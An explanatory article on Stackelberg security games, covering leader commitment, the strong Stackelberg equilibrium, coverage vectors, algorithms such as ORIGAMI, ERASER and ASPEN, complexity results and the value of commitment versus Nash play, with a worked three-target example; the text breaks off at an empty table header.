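# Stackelberg security games: why committing first pays, and when a locally best patrol is the best one

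## What is a Stackelberg security game?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model in which a *defender*, such as a police force, protects several places from an *attacker*, such as a smuggler or a terrorist group. The defender has too few patrols to protect every place at once, so it commits to a probability of protecting each one. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the patrols will be on a given day, and then picks a place to attack. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have both used software that solves such games to plan their patrols.

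Stackelberg security games are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book, available in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), studied competition between firms that choose how much to produce one after the other. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the market price is 5,000 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one firm fixes its output first, its most profitable choice is 2,000 units, and the other firm's best response is to make 1,000. The first firm then earns 2 million and the second earns 1 million.

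Security researchers kept Stackelberg's order of moves and replaced the firms with guards and attackers. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gave these games the compact form that later work used.

### Payoffs, best responses and commitment

Game theory describes a contest by listing each side's possible actions and giving each side a number, its *payoff*, for every combination of those actions. Each side prefers a higher payoff, or a higher average (expected) payoff when chance plays a part. An action is a *best response* to what the other side does if no other action gives the player a higher expected payoff.

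Conitzer (2016) uses a small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* to show what moving first can change. One player, the leader, chooses Up or Down, and the other, the follower, chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose simultaneously, the leader should play Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so both get 1. Up and Left form the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

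If the leader instead commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. Commitment here requires that the leader cannot take the choice back and that the follower sees it before acting. Merely announcing Down would not work, because a leader who was still free to change would switch to Up for the extra point. The follower would expect this, and the two would end up at Up and Left again.

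The leader can do even better by committing to a probability for each action, called a *mixed strategy*, instead of a single action, called a *pure strategy*. Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower expects a payoff of 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so chooses Right, and the leader's average payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

If the leader instead tossed a coin to decide which action to commit to, the follower would see the result before moving and, as Conitzer points out, the leader could never average more than 2. The advantage depends on the follower knowing the odds but not the outcome. A police force can therefore let an attacker study its patrols for months, but it must keep tomorrow's roster secret.

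### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

As the leader in this game moves the odds closer to one half, its payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, so the outcome depends on how the follower breaks the tie. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right, but only 0.5 if the follower chooses Left. In the second case the game has no best commitment, because the leader can improve on any odds short of one half by moving slightly closer to it.

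The usual way out is to assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* is then a commitment by the leader, together with a rule for how the follower reacts to every possible commitment, that meets three requirements:

1. Given the follower's reactions, no other commitment would pay the leader more.
2. The follower's reaction is a best response to every commitment, including those the leader does not make.
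3. Among equally good responses, the follower takes the one that is best for the leader.

Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, proposed both this tie rule and the opposite one, now called weak Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent follower does what is worst for the leader. Every Stackelberg game has a strong equilibrium, but some have no weak one, which is one reason most work on security uses the strong kind. The same choice arises outside game theory, wherever one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, explain that the favourable convention is then called "optimistic" and the unfavourable one "pessimistic".

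*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) repeats the standard argument for the favourable rule, which is that the defender can slightly reduce protection of the target it would prefer to see attacked. The attacker then has a strict reason to go there, and the defender loses almost nothing. This often works, and the rule is then a convenience that makes the best commitment well defined.

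Game theorists call the defender's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the *Stackelberg value* of the game. This value is global, meaning it is the highest payoff the defender can get from any commitment, not just the highest among similar commitments.

### Targets, schedules and coverage

In a security game the defender is the leader and the attacker the follower. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives the formal definition. The attacker chooses one target from a list. The defender assigns each patrol unit to a *schedule*, a group of targets that one unit covers together. At an airport where each dog team guards one terminal, every schedule contains a single target. An air marshal has to fly home, so a marshal's schedule might be an outbound and a return flight. Some units may be limited to certain schedules by where they start or when they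 are free.

A pure strategy for the defender is one complete assignment of units to schedules, and a mixed strategy gives each assignment a probability. The number of assignments grows very fast with the number of units and targets. An early system for the Los Angeles airport could list all of its roughly 800 ways of sending dogs to terminals, but Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate that 10 units and 100 targets give about 17 trillion assignments.

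They can avoid the list because the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a patrol was protecting it. The defender's plan can therefore be described by one number per target, its *coverage*, which is the probability that some unit protects it. The numbers for all targets form the *coverage vector*. For example, if the defender protects targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverage vector is (0.5, 1, 0.5). With 100 targets, 100 numbers replace the 17 trillion probabilities.

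Not every vector is feasible. When any unit can guard any single target, the defender can achieve every vector whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the number of units. Schedules that cover several targets restrict the choice. For example, with one unit and the two schedules {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the defender cannot guard targets 1 and 3 half the time each and leave target 2 unguarded, because every patrol passes through target 2.

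Much of the theory assumes that the defender can always reduce its coverage of any target, which makes the set of feasible coverage vectors *downward-closed*. The assumption is harmless for dog teams at terminals, because the defender can leave a team in the kennel. It is doubtful for air marshals. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a marshal could in principle fly one leg of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

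### Four payoffs and two conditions

Each target comes with four payoffs, one for each side if the attacker strikes while a patrol covers the target and one for each side if the target is uncovered. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender gets 5 for a covered attack and −20 for an uncovered one, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. The expected payoffs follow from the coverage c of the target:

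expected payoff = c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

With coverage of one half, the attacker expects 10 from this target and the defender expects −7.5.

A Stackelberg game is a security game if covering any target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there and lowers the attacker's. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use a more general version in which payoffs need not be linear in coverage. The defender's payoff from an attack rises continuously with the coverage of the attacked target, and the attacker's payoff falls.

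The conditions seem obvious, and they seldom fail for a single attack, but they can fail when attacks are repeated. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) studies a contest over several periods in which a successful attack removes the asset. An attacker who looks ahead may then prefer a covered asset to an uncovered one, because the covered asset survives and can be attacked again.

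Given a coverage vector, the targets that offer the attacker the highest expected payoff form the *attack set*. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker strikes the target in this set that is best for the defender. To predict which target that is, the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs. The attacker needs only his own payoffs and the coverage vector, except when he has to break a tie, which also requires the defender's payoffs.

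### Why the payoffs need not be opposites

Neither condition makes the game *zero-sum*, which would require one side's gain to always equal the other's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the games in deployed systems are not zero-sum. One reason is that an attacker cares about the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Another is that a target can be very valuable to its owner but only moderately interesting to everyone else.

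The difference affects what the defender should do. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one patrol unit and three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an uncovered target and 0 for attacking a covered one. The defender gets 0 if the attacked target is uncovered, and 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3 respectively.

A defender who wants to hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible covers each target one third of the time. This is the *minimax coverage* of the game. A defender who wants to maximize its own worst-case payoff, wherever the attack comes, instead chooses (6/11, 3/11, 2/11), which guarantees an expected payoff of 6/11 at every target. The two aims lead to the same coverage in a zero-sum game, but not in this one, where the defender does better with minimax coverage. Under equal coverage all three targets are in the attack set, so the tie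 rule sends the attacker to target 3 and the defender expects 1, nearly twice as much as 6/11.

### One patrol unit and three targets

Now take a defender with one patrol unit, which can guard one target at a time, and three targets with the following payoffs.

| | Attacker, if uncovered | Defender, if uncovered | Both, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | −18 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 8 | −9 | 0 |
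| Target 3 | 4 | −6 | 0 |

Both conditions hold, since 0 is better for the defender than any loss and worse for the attacker than any gain. The defender can choose any coverage vector whose entries add up to at most 1. Here is what happens under four of them.

| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker expects at 1, 2, 3 | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 8, 4 | target 2 | −9 |
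| (0, 1, 0) | 10, 0, 4 | target 1 | −18 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 6.67, 5.33, 2.67 | target 1 | −12 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 4, 4.8, 4 | target 2 | −5.4 |

If the defender always guards target 1, the most valuable one, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 9. If the defender always guards target 2, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 18. Covering each target a third of the time is worse than always guarding target 1, even though it is unpredictable. The attacker strikes target 1, which is unguarded two times out of three, and the defender loses 12 on average. This patrol spends a third of its time at target 3, which the attacker would not have struck anyway.

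Guarding target 1 all the time is wasteful too. Coverage of 0.2 would lower the attacker's expected payoff there to 8, the same as at target 2. Targets 1 and 2 would then make up the attack set, the tie rule would send the attacker to target 2, and the defender would get the same −9 with a fifth of the coverage. If the defender did not trust the tie rule, it could raise the coverage of target 1 to 0.21, and the attacker would strictly prefer target 2. Haghtalab and colleagues call a commitment *conservative* if it puts coverage only on targets in the attack set. Coverage of (0.2, 0, 0) is conservative, but (1, 0, 0) is not, because target 1 is no longer in the attack set.

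In the last row of the table, the unit is at target 1 on 60 percent of days and at target 2 on the rest, and the defender's expected loss falls to 5.4. The attacker prefers target 2, where he expects 4.8, to target 1, where he expects 4. The defender also prefers an attack on target 2, since an attack on target 1 would raise its expected loss to 7.2. In a zero-sum game, the two sides could never both prefer an attack on the same target.

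## What is the defender's best commitment, and how is it computed?

In the three-target example, a defender who covers target 1 on 60 percent of days and target 2 on the other 40 percent loses 5.4 on average. Shifting four percentage points of coverage from target 1 to target 2, to (0.56, 0.44, 0), lowers the loss to 5.04. The attacker still strikes target 2, where he expects 4.48, compared with 4.4 at target 1. Shifting one more point, to (0.55, 0.45, 0), raises the loss to 8.1, because the attacker now expects 4.5 at target 1 and only 4.4 at target 2, so he switches to target 1.

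The best commitment lies at the edge of this jump, at (5/9, 4/9, 0), where the defender loses exactly 5. Jumps like this make the best commitment awkward to compute. The defender's payoff changes gradually with coverage while the attacker keeps to the same target, but it can fall sharply when he switches.

### One linear program per target

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general way around this problem in 2006. For each target, their method finds the defender's best commitment among those that make the attacker willing to strike that target. The defender then uses whichever of these commitments gives the highest payoff. Since the attacker has to strike some target, this commitment is the best overall.

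Each of these searches is a *linear program*, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of unknowns. In the small game with Up and Down, the program for Right returns even odds, worth 2.5 to the leader, and the program for Left returns always playing Up, worth 1, so the leader picks even odds.

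Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, write the method for security games with coverage probabilities as the unknowns. When the units are identical and each guards a single target, the program for a target t is:

- maximise the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t,
- while the attacker expects no more at any other target than at t,
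- every coverage lies between 0 and 1, and the coverages add up to no more than the number of units.

If the attacker chooses target 2 in the example, the defender expects −9(1 − c₂), so it should cover target 2 as much as it can without driving him to another target. He stays only if 10(1 − c₁) is at most 8(1 − c₂), so c₁ must be at least 0.2 + 0.8c₂. Every extra day at target 2 therefore requires another 0.8 of a day at target 1. With one unit to divide, c₂ can rise to 4/9, and c₁ is then 5/9. Target 3 needs no protection, because the attacker would get only 4 there, less than the 40/9 (about 4.44) he expects at target 2. The defender's expected loss is 9 × 5/9 = 5.

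The program for target 1 allows coverage of up to 5/9 there, which again leaves 4/9 for target 2, and the defender loses 18 × 4/9 = 8. The program for target 3 has no solution. The attacker would be willing to strike target 3 only if coverage lowered his payoff to 4 at both other targets. That takes 0.6 at target 1 and 0.5 at target 2, or 1.1 in total, and the defender has only one unit.

The programs for targets 1 and 2 produce the same coverage vector and differ only in the attacker's assumed target. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets, so under the tie rule he attacks target 2, and the global value of the game is −5. A defender who does not trust the tie rule can use (0.56, 0.44, 0) instead, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.04.

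Kroer (2022), in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, notes that the method also proves a strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists. At least one of the linear programs is feasible, and a feasible linear program over a bounded set of commitments reaches its maximum. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge the separate programs into one linear program, which can also be read as the leader committing to a joint lottery over both players' actions.

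The general method has one unknown for every pure strategy of the defender, which is far too many in large games. With coverage probabilities, each program needs only one unknown per target. Kiekintveld and colleagues also put all the attacker's choices into a single program called ERASER, which adds a variable for each target that is 1 if the target is attacked and 0 if not. Such whole-number variables usually make a program slower to solve, and the same researchers found a method for security games that avoids them.

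### Lowering the attacker's payoff evenly

The method is called ORIGAMI, short for "Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference". It starts with no coverage anywhere and pushes down the attacker's best payoff until the patrols run out:

1. Sort the targets by what the attacker gets if they are uncovered. The highest one forms the attack set.
2. Take the next target on the list and work out how much coverage the attack set needs for the attacker to expect no more there than at this next target.
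3. If the defender has enough units, assign that coverage, add the next target to the attack set and go back to step 2.
4. If it does not, divide the remaining coverage within the attack set so that the attacker's payoffs there stay equal as they fall.

In step 2, lowering the attacker's expected payoff at a target to x takes coverage of (u − x)/(u − v), where u is his payoff if the target is uncovered and v is his payoff if it is covered. Here are the steps applied to the example.

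| Stage | Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 10 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Target 2 ties with target 1 | 8 | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| Target 3 would tie as well | 4 | (0.6, 0.5, 0) | 1.1, too many |
| Result | 40/9 | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 1 |

Once target 2 joins the attack set, the defender has 0.8 units of coverage left. Full coverage lowers the attacker's payoff by 10 at target 1 but only 8 at target 2, so target 2 needs five parts of coverage for every four at target 1 to keep the payoffs equal. Target 1 therefore gets another 0.36 and target 2 gets 0.44. The resulting coverage vector matches the one from the linear programs.

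ORIGAMI can also stop before the patrols run out. Suppose the defender had two units and the attacker could get 5 from target 1 even when a patrol covers it. To hold the attacker's payoff to 5, the defender would guard target 1 every day and target 2 on three days out of eight. The remaining 0.625 of a unit could not lower the payoff further, because the attacker could always get 5 at target 1.

The resulting coverage is minimax, and it is conservative because targets outside the attack set get no coverage. It is also the defender's best commitment. To do better, the defender would have to cover the attacked target more. With all units in use, that would mean covering another target in the attack set less, and the attacker would then attack that target instead.

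ORIGAMI doesn't use the defender's payoffs. If the defender lost 1,800 instead of 18 from an attack on target 1, the best coverage would still be (5/9, 4/9, 0). The defender's payoffs determine only which of the tied targets the attacker strikes under the tie rule, and so the defender's expected loss. With a loss that large, a defender would have good reason to put a little more coverage on target 1 than the exact tie requires.

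### How large a game these methods can solve

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared their methods with DOBSS, the fastest general algorithm at the time and the one used in the Los Angeles airport's software. On random games with 5 units and 20 targets, DOBSS took an average of 4.68 minutes and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS could not solve games with many more than 20 targets because it ran out of memory on a computer with 2 gigabytes.

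ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 units in 13.3 minutes, although such a game has more than 10⁶⁰ possible assignments of units to targets. ORIGAMI solved the same games in seconds. In a single trial with one million targets and 10,000 units, ORIGAMI finished in 1.51 hours.

The researchers also timed DOBSS and their own programs on realistic games. The airport game used real data. The air marshal games combined public flight information with invented payoffs, and a version of ERASER that handles pairs of flights solved them.

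| Game | Ways to assign the units | DOBSS | ERASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport, 6 dog teams, 8 terminals | 784 | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 435.6 seconds | 1.57 seconds |

Game size matters much less for ORIGAMI because it goes down a sorted list and does simple arithmetic for each target, without considering combinations of targets. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, later found an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of targets. It applies when all units are alike and neither side gains or loses anything from an attack on a covered target, as in the three-target example.

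### From coverage to a daily roster

A coverage vector gives the probability that each target is covered, but each day the defender has to send each unit somewhere. With one unit, the defender can simply draw lots every morning, sending the unit to target 1 with probability 5/9 and to target 2 with probability 4/9.

With a second unit, the defender in the example could reduce the attacker's payoff to 40/19, or about 2.1, at all three targets. The best coverage would be (15/19, 14/19, 9/19), and the defender's expected loss would fall from 5 to about 2.4. If each unit drew its target separately, both would sometimes go to the same target and leave the other two uncovered. The defender should instead draw a pair of targets, which is the same as choosing one target to leave empty. The probability of leaving a target empty is one minus its coverage, which is 4/19 for target 1, 5/19 for target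 2 and 10/19 for target 3.

This works for any number of identical units that each guard one target. Kiekintveld and colleagues show why geometrically. The coverage vectors that use all the units form a solid shape whose corners contain only zeros and ones. Each corner is therefore an assignment of units, and every other point is a weighted average of corners, where the weights are the probabilities of the assignments.

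Units may also differ in which targets they can guard. Suppose unit A can go anywhere but unit B cannot go to target 1. The defender can then plan to send A to target 1 with probability 15/19 and to target 2 with probability 4/19, and B to target 2 with probability 10/19 and to target 3 with probability 9/19. These probabilities add up to the right coverage, but they do not yet ensure that A and B never go to target 2 on the same day.

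A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that a suitable roster exists. The probabilities form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a weighted average of tables that contain only 0s and 1s, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each of those tables is a possible assignment for one day. This example has three: A at 1 and B at 2 with probability 10/19, A at 1 and B at 3 with probability 5/19, and A at 2 and B at 3 with probability 4/19. The restriction on unit B does not lower the defender's payoff in this case. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use the theorem to show that the defender can quickly find both the best coverage and a matching roster whenever each unit guards one target at a time.

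Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, points out that a defender with n targets can produce any feasible coverage vector by mixing at most n + 1 assignments. With 10 units and 100 targets, that is at most 101 of the 17 trillion possible assignments.

### When one unit covers several targets

When a unit covers several targets at once, there may be no roster that produces the computed coverage. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five flights and three air marshals. The possible tours pair flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. No flight may carry more than one marshal.

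A program that tracks only probabilities can use each of the five tours half the time. That takes 2.5 marshals on average, fewer than the three available, and since every flight belongs to two tours, every flight seems to have a marshal all the time. No actual roster does this, because two tours that do not overlap cover four flights, and any third tour would put a second marshal on some flight. The defender's best option is to leave one randomly chosen flight without a marshal each day, which gives every flight a coverage of 0.8. The air marshal version of ERASER wrongly returns full coverage in this case.

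The error overstates the defender's expected payoff. In this example the defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a covered flight and −5 if he strikes an uncovered one. With full coverage the defender would expect 1, but with the true coverage of 0.8 it expects −0.2.

Such failures have causes other than the limit of one marshal per flight. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr describe six targets in two rings of three, where each unit covers two neighbouring targets and the defender has three units. At least one target is always uncovered because one ring gets at most one unit, even though using every pair half the time again appears to cover everything. Units with different abilities can cause the same problem even without such rings. Suppose four targets form the corners of a square, one unit covers either the top two or the bottom two, and another covers either diagonal pair. Whatever the two units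 do, they overlap at one corner and miss another.

### Which problems are hard

In some of these cases, the defender can still find the best commitment quickly by another method. In others it probably cannot, because the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. A method counts as fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out which kinds of security games can be solved in polynomial time and which are NP-hard.

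| Targets that one unit covers | Identical units | Units with different abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Two, always one from each of two groups, such as an outbound and a return flight | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Any two | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The argument for three targets starts from an NP-hard puzzle, which is to pick 100 groups of three from a list so that together they contain all 300 objects. Each object becomes a target, each group becomes a schedule, and the defender has 100 units. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. The defender can expect a payoff of 1 only if every target is covered every day, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that always computed the best commitment quickly would therefore also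 solve the puzzle quickly. The result holds even though a unit in this model may cover only some of the targets in its schedule.

Xu proves a general rule behind these cases. For any given set of possible assignments of units to targets, there is a polynomial-time method for computing the best commitment if and only if there is one for the defender's best-response problem. In that problem, each target has a weight, which can stand for how likely and how damaging an attack on it is, and the defender has to find the single assignment that covers the most weight.

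One direction of the proof uses a zero-sum game to test whether the defender can achieve a given coverage, such as covering target 1 with probability 0.5 and target 2 with probability 0.8. In Xu's construction, the defender gets 1/0.5 = 2 for a covered attack on target 1, 1/0.8 = 1.25 for one on target 2, and 0 for any uncovered attack. The desired coverage would give the defender an expected payoff of exactly 1 at both targets, so the defender can guarantee itself 1 only if it can cover each target at least that much. Solving the game therefore shows whether the coverage is possible. A known result in optimisation then turns a fast test of which coverage vectors are possible into a fast way of finding the heaviest assignment.

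Whether a new security problem is hard therefore depends only on how the patrols work. For dog teams at airport terminals, the best response is just to guard the targets with the largest weights. For US Coast Guard boats that escort the Staten Island ferries, each boat's route is a path through a grid of places and times, and finding the best set of routes is a flow problem that well-known algorithms solve quickly. Airport passenger screening is hard because one passenger may need several machines, and the defender has to fit passengers into the machines' limited capacity.

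The rule also means that assuming opposite payoffs for the defender and attacker does not make a hard scheduling problem easier in general, though individual games can still be simple. In an example from Xu, a road connects every two junctions of a network, and each guard stands at a junction and protects all the roads that meet there. The best-response problem is NP-hard. But if all roads are equally valuable and the defender gets 1 for a protected road and 0 for an unprotected one, by symmetry the defender's best commitment is to pick the junctions at random.

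### Generating rosters as needed

Many air marshal tours have three or more flights, so they fall in the hard part of the table. With 100 flights, three-flight tours and 10 marshals, Jain and colleagues count up to 100,000 possible tours, and there are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to assign 10 marshals to that many tours. Their algorithm, ASPEN, works directly with complete assignments, so the coverage it produces can always be delivered by actual assignments. It uses *column generation* to avoid listing every assignment.

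For each target that the attacker might strike, ASPEN starts with a few assignments and solves a linear program for the best way to mix them. The solution also gives every target a dual value, which measures how much a little more coverage there would be worth to the defender. ASPEN then finds the assignment whose covered targets have the highest total dual value. If adding this assignment would improve the mix, ASPEN adds it and solves the linear program again. If not, no other assignment would improve the mix either, so the current mix is optimal. In the ring of five flights, the process ends with the five assignments that each leave one flight empty.

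Finding the best new assignment is Xu's best-response problem again, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Jain and colleagues represent it as a flow through a network, where each marshal is one unit of flow and each tour is a path from a source to a common end point. Marshals who stay at home follow an extra path.

ASPEN also avoids solving a separate program for every target. It first runs a relaxed version of ORIGAMI that ignores most of the scheduling limits. Since those limits can only hurt the defender, the relaxed game gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff from an attack on each target. ASPEN examines targets from the highest bound to the lowest and stops once the best payoff it has found is at least as high as the next bound. If the three-target example had scheduling limits, the bounds would be −5 for target 2 and −8 for target 1. If the defender could get −5.5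 from an attack on target 2, ASPEN would not need to examine target 1. Jain and colleagues developed this bound because the standard one, which lets the attacker's choice take fractional values, worked poorly in their experiments.

Some security problems do not fit the coverage model. If an attacker drives through a city to reach his target, a checkpoint anywhere along the route can stop him, so the payoffs depend on his whole path and not on the coverage of a single place. For such road networks, Tsai, Yin and colleagues (*Urban Security*, 2010) solve a much smaller, approximate game with a linear program and then convert its solution into checkpoint placements. They prove that the conversion is correct under certain assumptions, and they tested the approach on part of the Mumbai road network.

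## What does the defender gain by committing, and must the attacker be watching?

With the best coverage in the three-target example, the defender loses 5 on average, assuming the attacker knows the odds before he chooses a target. An attacker who cannot watch the patrols must choose without knowing them, so the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium. The difference between the defender's average payoffs in the two cases is the value of commitment.

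In the two-by-two game with Up and Down, which Korzhyk and colleagues also use, committing to a pure strategy raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2, and committing to a mixed one raises it to 2.5. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, analyse such gains in various types of games and measure the benefits of pure and mixed commitment separately.

### Why the leader cannot lose by committing

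In any game with two players and finitely many actions, the leader's best commitment pays at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues credit this observation to von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. The argument has four steps:

1. The leader can commit to any mixed strategy, including the one it would play in its favourite Nash equilibrium.
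2. In that equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to the leader's strategy. If the follower mixes several actions, each of them is a best response.
3. After the commitment, the follower faces the same strategy and so has the same best responses to choose from. Under the tie rule it takes the one the leader likes best, which pays the leader at least as much as the equilibrium did.
4. The leader's best commitment pays at least as much as this one.

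The same holds for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known lottery and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. The follower can work out the odds of the leader's actions from its own recommendation, and the recommended action is a best response to those odds. The leader's payoff is an average over the follower's possible recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives the leader at least that average. The leader can commit to the odds that the follower would infer from that recommendation.

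Step 3 needs the tie rule. In the three-target example, an attacker who broke the tie at (5/9, 4/9, 0) against the defender would strike target 1, and the defender would lose 8, which is worse than the Nash equilibrium worked out below. A tiny shift of coverage prevents this in the example, but in some games no shift removes the tie. Von Stengel and Zamir cover those games by comparing the whole set of payoffs the leader may get in equilibrium with the leader's Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs.

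They also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) study one such game in *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games*. A defender moves first, an insider who can see the defender's choice moves second, and an attacker moves last. They derive a condition under which every Stackelberg solution is also a Nash equilibrium, and bound the distance between the two kinds of solution when the condition fails.

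### The same patrol, a different attack

If the attacker in the three-target example cannot see the coverage probabilities, the defender's coverage in the Nash equilibrium is still (5/9, 4/9, 0), and only the attacker behaves differently.

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the odds | target 2 every time | 4.44 | −5 |
| Attacker cannot see them | target 1 a third of the time, otherwise target 2 | 4.44 | −6 |

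An attacker who cannot see the odds must avoid being predictable. If he always struck target 2, the defender would keep its unit there every day, and he would do better at target 1. In equilibrium he therefore strikes target 1 with probability 1/3 and target 2 with probability 2/3, so that the defender gains nothing by moving its unit. Guarding target 1 saves the defender 18 when he strikes there, and guarding target 2 saves 9, so each is worth 6 on average.

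The attacker can strike target 2 every time without lowering his own payoff, because a committed defender cannot move its unit in response. Under this coverage, the defender loses 8 on average when target 1 is attacked and 5 when target 2 is attacked. Without commitment, a third of the attacks fall on target 1, which raises the defender's average loss from 5 to 6.

The defender needs a mixed commitment to get this benefit. If it commits to guarding a single target every day, its best choice is target 1, and it still loses 9, compared with 6 without commitment. The guarantee does not apply to pure commitments because the Nash strategy in this game is mixed, so the defender cannot carry out step 1 with a pure commitment.

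The attacker would also gain by moving first. If he could commit to the mix in the table and the defender broke the tie in his favour, the defender would guard target 1 and the attacker would expect 8 × 2/3, or about 5.33. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, discuss a possible way to define the solution of a game by what each player can get by committing. It is hard to imagine terrorists or smugglers committing this way, since they would have to announce their odds and then keep to them.

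### Turning the game into a zero-sum one

Korzhyk and colleagues explain why the coverage is the same in both cases. They start with the simultaneous game and replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. In the example, the defender then loses 10, 8 or 4 when the attacker hits an uncovered target, instead of 18, 9 or 6.

The attacker's payoffs do not change, so neither do his best responses. The defender's best responses depend only on how much it gains by covering each target, which is the probability of an attack there times the difference between its covered and uncovered payoffs. Changing the attack probabilities can therefore exactly offset the change in the defender's payoffs.

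To do this, one multiplies each attack probability by the defender's old difference, divides by the attacker's difference, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, this gives 1/3 × 18/10 = 0.6 for target 1 and 2/3 × 9/8 = 0.75 for target 2. After rescaling, the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 4/9 and target 2 with probability 5/9. The defender now saves 40/9 at either target, so it is still indifferent between them and (5/9, 4/9, 0) is still a best response.

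Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to one in the zero-sum game with the same coverage, and vice versa. In a zero-sum game, a player's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies. Minimax coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs, so it is the same in both games. The defender's Nash coverages are thus exactly its minimax coverages in any security game with a single attack, even when patrols must follow fixed schedules.

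The defender's payoffs still affect where the attacker strikes. If the defender lost 1,800 instead of 18 from an attack on target 1, the attacker would strike it only once in 201 times, because even a small chance of such a large loss keeps the defender indifferent. The defender would lose about 9 on average, compared with 5 under commitment.

An attacker who cannot watch must therefore know the defender's payoffs to work out his own strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues consider that assumption much harder to justify than the assumption that he knows the odds.

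### Why the defender cannot pick the wrong equilibrium

When a game has several Nash equilibria, the players often don't know which one to play. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right, but they collide if they choose different equilibria. This kind of mismatch cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

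Korzhyk and colleagues extend this property to security games. Given two equilibria, they convert both to the zero-sum game, swap the attacker strategies, and convert back. The two new pairs are also equilibria. So if each side plays an equilibrium strategy, neither has reason to regret its choice, even if the strategies come from different equilibria.

The attacker expects the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender may not. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one unit:

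| | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
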